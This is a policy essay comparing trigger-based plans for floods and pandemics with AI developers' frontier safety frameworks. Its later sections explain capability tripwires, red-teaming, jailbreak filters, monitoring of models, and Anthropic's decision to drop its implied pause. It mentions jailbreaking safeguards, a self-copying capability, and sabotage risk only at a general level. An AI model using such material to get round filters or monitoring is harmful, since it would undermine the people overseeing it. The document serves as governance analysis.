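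The trigger became less precise over time. By August 2021 the threshold for the top stage was a range of 50 to 90 admissions a day, depending on how fast they were rising, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19*. The average had been inside that range for several days, and was at 67, when the city declared the stage. Unlike a single number, a range lets officials account for how fast a surge is growing, but it also lets them wait.

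Arslan, Morton and colleagues (2021) found in *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* that Austin also needed a different rule for relaxing restrictions than for tightening them. In 21% of their simulations of the more contagious Delta variant, the city moved down to its lowest stage before the end of the year, and all of those runs then had a rapid surge that could threaten intensive-care capacity. The surges disappeared when the city also had to wait for reported cases to fall below 5 per 100,000 people over a week. Case counts were therefore useful as a second check before lifting restrictions, although they were a poor signal for imposing them.

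### The swine flu declaration of 2009

New York and Austin each chose an indicator for their own plan, but trouble can also arise when one organisation declares a stage for its own purposes and others tie expensive actions to it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, which described how far a new virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Several governments had standing contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, the highest. When WHO declared phase 6 for H1N1 "swine flu" on 11 June 2009, those governments were committed to buying vaccine before anyone knew how dangerous the disease would be. It turned out milder than planners had feared, and some governments had far more vaccine than they could use.

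Critics accused WHO of removing references to severity from its pandemic guidelines in April 2009, just as the outbreak began. WHO denied this, according to IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010).

Ordering early may have been reasonable. Vaccine takes months to produce, and reliable figures on severity come only after many people have fallen ill, so a government that waits for those figures may get its vaccine after the worst has passed. Under the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance of a severe pandemic could justify the order. The weakness was that one declaration triggered the whole purchase. A contract with two triggers could have reserved factory capacity when the virus spread and set the number of doses once there was some evidence of severity.

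WHO published an independent committee's review of the response as *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011). A draft of the review called WHO's pandemic definition and phases "needlessly complex", as Cheng (2011) reported in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*. The committee recommended that WHO and its member states develop ways to measure severity and use them for seasonal flu too, according to a summary by ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency. It also wanted better advance agreements on delivering vaccine, so it did not object to deciding such things beforehand.

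In 2013 WHO issued new guidance that separated its global phases from national responses and advised governments to act on their own assessment of the risk. A country therefore no longer has to respond to a mild or distant outbreak because of the global phase. But a government without its own trigger has to decide afresh in each pandemic, which makes it tempting to delay.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

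The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2017 to send money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Part of it worked as insurance. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, but they would lose some or all of their money to the affected countries if an outbreak met conditions in the contract. This was an automatic plan in the sense used earlier, because nobody had to approve the payment once the conditions were met.

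The conditions varied by disease. For COVID-19, those that the World Bank (2020) lists include:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases;
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.

The outbreak had to meet seven conditions in all, including a growing number of cases, and it had done so by 17 April 2020, according to Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing*. The insurance then released $195.84 million. WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, more than five weeks before the payout.

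When a contract requires every condition to hold, the payment date is the date on which the outbreak meets the last of them:

payment date = latest of (date condition 1 is met, date condition 2 is met, …, date condition 7 is met).

Each extra condition can therefore only delay the money. China alone had reported more than 250 deaths by the beginning of February, but the 12-week wait ruled out any payment before late March, and the remaining conditions were not met until April. By contrast, Lee County's evacuation table gave four combinations of surge height and probability for Zone A, and any one of them was enough.

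The insurance never paid for Ebola, even though one of the disease's deadliest outbreaks on record killed more than 2,000 people in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020. According to Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, the contract required more than 250 confirmed deaths and an impact beyond a single country. Only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda, so the outbreak did not meet the second condition.

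Artemis defended the design, arguing that critics often overlooked its purpose, which was to cover global pandemic threats and not an outbreak confined to one country. That describes the contract fairly, but the design didn't help Congo, where early money might have reduced the chance of the disease spreading abroad. If an outbreak must cross a border before the money is paid, the money can't prevent that crossing.

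Meenan, who works on risk finance at the Centre for Disaster Protection, credits the facility with paying out more than the public money put into it, and says the idea of arranging pandemic funds in advance proved sound. Most criticism has concerned the complexity of the triggers and the late payment for COVID-19. Looser conditions would have meant higher interest, because investors demand more when they are more likely to lose their money. With the same budget, the Bank could have insured a smaller sum that arrived sooner.

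The facility could also have split the money, as the planners on the Jamuna did, with a small early payment on weak evidence and a larger one on strong evidence. It did have a separate cash fund for outbreaks that fell outside the insurance conditions, and that fund paid for the Ebola response in Congo.

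## How is an if-then commitment for AI built?

The World Bank's pandemic insurance relied on counts of cases and deaths, so it could pay only after an outbreak had killed people. AI developers want to act before anyone uses a model to cause a disaster, and at that point they can measure only the model itself. They have therefore based their if-then commitments on capability evaluations, usually promising to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready.

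### From a proposal to a common practice

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers adopt *responsible scaling policies*. Each developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and would stop building more capable models once it reached that limit. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Frontier safety framework* is now the general name for a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards.

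*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) called on the major AI companies to make "if-then commitments" quickly, to cover the time until governments could regulate. The month it appeared, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments that they would each set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

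Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, explained it later in 2024 in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He has since joined Anthropic. The primer builds one commitment from start to finish, without the commercial and legal caution of a company policy.

### Choosing the tripwire

Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make these weapons, and very few of them want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model.

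The *tripwire capability* is the "if" part of the commitment. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep knowledge of the subject. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

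This 10% is different from the probability p in the cost-loss rule. It is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the danger also depends on how many people try. Suppose n people try each year, the model raises their chance of success from s₀ to s₁, and a successful attack causes a loss L. Safeguards that cancel the model's contribution are then worth having if they cost less per year than

n × (s₁ − s₀) × L.

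If one person attempts an attack every hundred years, the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%, and a successful attack costs $10 trillion, safeguards are worth up to $9 billion a year. (Karnofsky cites one estimate that COVID-19 caused $13.8 trillion in lost output.) But a capability evaluation provides evidence only about s₁, the chance of success with the model's help. Developers have to guess the number of attempts, whereas the planners on the Jamuna had records of past floods.

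Some dangers don't suit a tripwire. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best for a small number of separate, preventable catastrophes, and worse for harm that builds up over many small incidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets thresholds only for capabilities whose harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework because it didn't meet these criteria. According to Fortune (2025), the company now handles that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

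### Testing for something too dangerous to try

A river gauge measures the water directly, but nobody can let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. Karnofsky describes a ladder of tests that starts with this impossible experiment and descends to quicker and less direct ones:

1. In the ideal experiment, novices with basic equipment try to make and release a weapon. Some have the AI model and the rest have only search engines and textbooks. The comparison would show exactly what the model adds, but the experiment is far too dangerous.
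2. Researchers can give novices laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a harmless substitute such as a pathogen that can't spread between people. These studies are slow and expensive.
3. A human expert can play the part of a future AI model by advising novices over a chat service. This doesn't test any model, but it shows at which steps expert help matters most. Researchers can turn the conversations into automated questions, for instance by asking a model to find the fault in a photograph of someone's experiment.
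4. Researchers can simply ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. This was the most common kind of test in 2024.

The lower tests are easier than making a weapon, so they are much better at ruling a danger out than at confirming one. If a model can't answer textbook questions, it is unlikely to replace an expert, but it may answer them all and still be no help to a novice whose cell culture keeps dying. Once a model passes the easy tests, the developer has to pay for harder ones or treat the model as dangerous without knowing whether it is.

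OpenAI uses a shortened version of the ladder. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. A high score only starts an inquiry, which the committee settles by judging all the evidence.

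Even a good test can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may do better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, so testers have to work hard to get its best performance. It may also do well because it saw similar questions during training.

For these reasons Karnofsky recommends a *buffer*: safeguards are required when tests suggest the model is getting close to the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would test its models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and the tests would leave a sixfold buffer. A model that passed one test should therefore not reach the dangerous capability before the next.

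The sixfold buffer was hard to apply in practice. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public history of its policy that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. A flood planner who knows how fast the river rises can work out how early to act, but AI developers could not say how much more training would turn a harmless score into a dangerous one.

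### Safeguards, or delay

The "then" part of Karnofsky's commitment has two conditions. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined attacker from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's parameters securely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Neither condition works without the other, because someone who steals the parameters can undo the model's training to refuse.

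A *red team* checks the first condition by trying to trick the model into helping, and certifies the safeguards only if the team fails. Security is harder to certify because one weakness can undo the other protections. Several developers rely on guidelines from the American research institute RAND that grade security by the kind of attacker it can stop.

If a developer can't meet both conditions, it should not release the model or even keep it. It would probably have to pause development as the model approached the tripwire, since finishing the model would already break the commitment. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the matching commitment would be not to release its parameters. Karnofsky regards whether to make that commitment as an open question, because open models have large benefits and some risks may justify better security without justifying a ban on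 release.

The possibility of delay gives AI developers an option that flood planners lack. The Jamuna rises whether or not the cash is ready, but a developer can postpone its own model until the safeguards are. (It can't postpone anyone else's.)

### The parts that are usually missing

The table sets Karnofsky's example beside the flood plan for the Jamuna.

| Part of the plan | Jamuna floods | Karnofsky's example |
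|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Forecast river level at one gauge | Results of capability evaluations |
| Threshold | 0.85 metres above danger level | A substantial chance that a novice succeeds, minus a buffer |
| Action | Cash and supplies for families | Safeguards against misuse and theft, or delay |
| Who watches | A Red Crescent team | Mainly the developer |
| Reserved money | $5.34 million | None |
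| Escape clause | A UN official may pause the plan | The developer may stop complying if a rival without such commitments is close to a more capable model |
| Stop rule | No cash if the second forecast fails to confirm the first | None for the safeguards |

A delay ends when the safeguards are ready, but the example has no condition for relaxing those safeguards. One sensible condition would be strict controls on materials and DNA synthesis, which Karnofsky notes might make weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Colorado seemed to abandon its promise when it changed its dial, but a developer that wrote down such a condition beforehand could relax its filters later without giving that impression.

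OpenAI's framework has a weak stop rule for the most serious cases. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls when the halt may end.

The lack of an outside auditor matters more. The developer usually runs the tests, interprets them and bears the consequences, so it has excellent information but a strong bias. That combination is what made the earlier choice between rules and discretion so hard. Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to succeed in the long run only with qualified external auditors and regulatory backing.

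The frameworks also don't set money aside. OpenAI makes its chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, responsible for funding the safeguards, and Anthropic requires a designated officer to see that resources are sufficient. The sums can be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's most capable models took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That computing power could otherwise have served customers or trained the next model.

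### Four companies' frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its April 2025 framework, but it was still applying that framework when it released a new model in September. The table also covers the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It gives one threshold for each company.

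| Developer | Threshold | Safeguard | Who decides | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters, controlled access, searches for ways round the filters, and security controls | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stricter industry-wide measures bind Anthropic only under certain conditions about competitors |
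| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm from weapons of mass destruction | Security controls, and a written case for safety before general release | A company governance body | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
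| Meta | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts | Senior managers | Only harm that existing tools could not already enable counts |

The thresholds resemble Karnofsky's tripwire, but none of the four in the table includes a figure like his 10%. OpenAI, for example, must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that this is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

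All four companies leave the decision to their own people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the company's leaders may decide without it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right answer. A risk report must be reviewed externally if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Those reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

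The escape clauses differ more than the thresholds. Fortune noted that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival already had, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if it had made it safe enough. The new policy also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. But if every developer had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

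Until February 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. It now lists the protections it expects to maintain regardless, and stronger ones that it says the whole industry should adopt. It will delay a highly capable model to meet the stronger standard if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, is containing the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

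This reverses the burden of proof. Under Karnofsky's escape clause, the commitment holds until the developer finds that a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only once the company has good evidence about its rivals, which it expects to lack in many cases. A developer that is unsure about its rivals would therefore be bound under Karnofsky's version but not under Anthropic's, although Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

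### What the law makes binding

Voluntary frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A developer of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, explain in it how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow what it has published. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. (Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents.)

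Neither law sets the capability level at which a safeguard is required. A developer in California may change its own thresholds, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but doesn't stop it from making a weaker one. The penalties are also small. A developer that breaks its own framework in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 17 hours.

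The EU's code of practice is stricter about the decision itself. Developers sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels in measurable terms, state which levels they would accept, and not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable. They still propose the levels themselves but must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

A company can also decide which of its promises the law will cover. OpenAI uses *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, as its designated framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy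 is therefore probably outside its legal duty to follow its framework, although a misleading public statement about that promise could still cause legal trouble.

Separate documents are practical because a company that could be fined for missing any ambitious goal would probably set fewer of them. But anyone who wants to know whether a commitment is enforceable has to check which document it is in.

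### Can people who disagree about timing agree on a condition?

Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment is a natural compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support it because they expect it to bring strong safeguards, and people who expect those capabilities late or never can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

A short calculation shows when this works. Let q be the probability that a model reaches the tripwire, B the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, C the cost of the safeguards, and K the cost of testing and preparation, which the developer pays in any case. The commitment is worthwhile if

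q × (B − C) > K.

If K is close to zero, anyone who thinks B is larger than C should agree to the commitment, however small they think q is. Suppose B is $10 billion, C is $1 billion and K is $50 million. Even someone who puts q at 1% should accept, because 1% of $9 billion is $90 million, which is more than K. But if K is $1 billion, q has to be above about 11%, so disagreements about timing matter again.

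Preparation has been costly. Anthropic reported that its security, misuse and research teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. A generous buffer adds to the cost because the developer pays for safeguards sooner, and sometimes for a model that turns out to be harmless. People who agree on the condition can still disagree about how much to spend before it is met.

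They also have to agree that B is larger than C. Someone who thinks a lack of laboratory skill, rather than a lack of advice, stops most attackers will give B a low value even for a very capable model. At the other extreme, Karnofsky concedes that the framework may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent, because no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability.

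The record partly supports the claim. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and legislators later passed laws built on the same idea. But the companies agreed to set thresholds without agreeing on what they should be, and the American laws also let companies choose their own. A sceptic who signed because the trigger seemed remote also has a reason to renegotiate once it comes close, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example gives in and builds the levees.

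Competition creates a further disagreement that a condition about capability can't settle. Two companies may agree that a model is dangerous and that safeguards would do society more good than harm, yet each may refuse to adopt them unless the other does. Anthropic now declines to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to control the pace of progress collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor them. Karnofsky warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

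## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds?

The first thresholds that AI models reached required filters and tighter security, which developers put in place without having to hold back a finished model. The higher thresholds in the same policies required much more. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before it had declared that any model had reached one of those higher thresholds.

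### The first crossings

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3 was for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It added filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection against model theft. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4.

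Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Its tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, and nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon reached comparable points, which they disclosed in the documents they published with each model.

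| Date | Model | What the developer found | What it did | Last change to its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | It had passed an early-warning mark for help with cyberattacks, but not the threshold itself | Planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards | February 2025 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | Activated ASL-3 on release | Eight days earlier |
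| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated it as "High" in biology anyway, with automated monitors from release | April 2025 |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | It had passed an early-warning mark for help with weapons of mass destruction | Added safeguards as a precaution | February 2025 |
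| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI could not rule out "High" capability in cybersecurity | Treated it as "High", with monitoring and wider access for vetted security professionals | April 2025 |

None of these developers had proof that its model had crossed a threshold. They acted because they could not rule this out or because the model had come close. The buffer that Karnofsky recommended in 2024 is meant to prompt action in such cases. Google DeepMind's early-warning marks resemble the readiness trigger on the Jamuna, because both start preparations before the full response is due.

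When a release called for safeguards, they were working from the first day. This is better evidence of preparation than of quick reactions, because a developer chooses when to release its model. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. It described four layers: vetting of users who needed exemptions, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for repairing the filters once somebody finds a *jailbreak*, a way of tricking the model into giving forbidden answers.

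### Rules that changed shortly before

Anthropic also revised its rules three times in the months before the activation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists these changes and the reasons for them.

In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded one trigger. Under its first policy, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running would have required ASL-3 safeguards. Under the second, this ability only prompted further tests, because the company had decided that the ability did not require them at the levels originally considered. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

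Anthropic made the third change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation. The ASL-3 standard already did not require security against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway.

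That reason follows from the original goal, so the change looks better than Colorado's decision to move its lockdown threshold. But the timing was awkward, because the amendment brought the written standard closer to what the company could achieve shortly before it took effect. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed ASL-3 would stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the model's parameters, and that this was unrealistic in the time available.

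### What the policy made the company do

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The company's researchers developed *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy created pressure to stop weapons-related jailbreaks.

Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and persuade partner companies to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a public goal backed by the leadership, and one officer who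 met regularly with the departments.

Psychologists find a different benefit in individuals, who mostly need help noticing the right moment. A company is unlikely to forget that it is about to release a model, but it can easily fail to get a dozen teams to treat the same job as urgent.

Publishing the reasoning helped too. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He also says he isn't sure the filters were worth all the effort.

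Results for security were more mixed. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a model's huge parameter file out of them. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from ordinary security work that protects against many more threats.

According to Anthropic, some other developers followed it in adding filters for biological weapons. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic introduced its first. It is hard to know how many would have done so without Anthropic's example, because governments were also pressing for such policies in 2023 and 2024.

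Two pieces of evidence count against calling the filters a success. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, who had not studied the question for long, estimated that jailbreaking any model would take about ten hours of effort, which would barely delay somebody building a weapon. And in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The danger was probably limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but the company had missed a gap in the safeguard it had worked hardest on.

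### Why Anthropic gave up the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

One of several reasons for the change was that competitors would not also stop. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would treat a pause as a chance to catch up.

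A pause might still have been useful as an alarm. Karnofsky accepts that pausing could be right in some future cases, but he expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous, so a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. His argument is weaker if governments would take a costly pause more seriously than a published warning, which is unknown because nobody has tried one.

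The highest safeguards were also unachievable at the time. Karnofsky says people generally understood the next levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, although Anthropic had never fully defined those levels. RAND has concluded that the top grade in its security guidelines is currently impossible to achieve and would probably require help from national security agencies. Yet Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be the same.

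The original policy had relied on governments to close this gap. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became this capable, the world would see the danger and help put the safeguards in place. When that help did not come, the company could have defined the next safety levels in a way that was easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The ASL-4 target also stopped motivating staff because it was out of reach. Preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and concrete, but staff working towards ASL-4 could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline was far away. Karnofsky now thinks commitments drive work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable.

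### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

The remaining reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since doing so would have obliged it to pause or slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure himself.

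The financial consequences of crossing a threshold can bias the risk estimate even if nobody lies. Suppose a policy treats a threshold as crossed once there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and the tests would support any estimate between 6% and 16%. If crossing the threshold means adding a cheap filter, the staff have little reason to care which estimate they adopt. If it means losing $10 billion, they will look hard for flaws in the tests that point to 16% but not in those that point to 6%. Each criticism may be fair, but the final estimate will still be too low.

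A simple formula shows the effect. Let T be the written threshold, D the cost to the company of declaring it crossed, and k the amount by which each unit of cost lowers the staff's estimate. The company then declares a crossing only when an unbiased estimate would exceed

T + kD.

If the company's estimate falls by half a percentage point for every $1 billion a response would cost, a $10 billion pause lowers it by five points. The company would then pause only when an unbiased estimate reached 15% instead of 10%. At an unbiased estimate of 12%, it would add the cheap filter but not pause. A harsher consequence does more good when it happens, but makes the company slower to admit that it is due.

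The earlier example, of an official who bore only half of a flood's cost, was simpler to solve. Someone else made the 8% forecast, so a rule to act at 5% left the official no room for bias. When the organisation that must act also makes the forecast, a fixed rule moves the bias from the decision into the estimate. On the Jamuna, the national flood centre forecast the water level, and the agencies that relied on the forecast received money when the trigger was met, so any temptation was to declare it met too early.

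A company can reduce this pressure by giving the judgement to somebody who doesn't bear the consequences, or by making it less consequential to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic mainly chose the second. Karnofsky argues that staff can write more honestly about risk when a bad conclusion doesn't have extreme consequences for their employer. However, an honest warning then triggers a weaker response.

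Karnofsky is one insider and had argued for the change for a year, so his account is not neutral. But the company's record shows that one decision had become close. A threshold called AI R&D-4 covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later the new policy abolished the threshold.

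### Was it a broken promise?

The commenter who doubted the filters also accuses Anthropic of breaking its word. The commenter says that employees described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and that they dismissed warnings that the company could never withstand state-backed hackers and would eventually change its standards. The commenter considers the written right to revise the policy a poor defence, because people who pointed to it at the time were met with scorn.

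Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He says Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how people would read it. But he disagrees that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself, and wants people to judge each revision on its merits.

His other defence is that the commitment was always conditional. According to GovAI, the escape clause in the first policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second policy widened it considerably, to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The company would then have made the case to the US government for regulation.

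Anthropic's promise had an escape clause, but the company never invoked it. When METR first proposed such policies in 2023, it wanted any developer that used an escape clause to tell its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic gained the same freedom without making that admission. Karnofsky replies that the admission would have been untrue, because catastrophic risk from current systems was not high. He adds that waiting until the last moment would have taught other companies to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thought that keeping a second, incompatible plan in reserve would have confused the staff.

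GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first and came to a more favourable view. They compare three courses open to the company:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added.
- It could drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks.

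They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so no longer breaks a public promise. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might weaken them without publishing anything in return.

GovAI also points out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. If the central problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic ought to press harder for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

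### What took its place

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy had implied for the higher levels, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals with target dates. Missing one doesn't delay a model, but the company promises to report progress and to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to supply enough pressure. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects on its first list. It also planned to build an internal system that found at least as many jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its *bug bounty* combined, a scheme that pays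 people to report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judges its own success, so finishing early may also mean the goal was easy.

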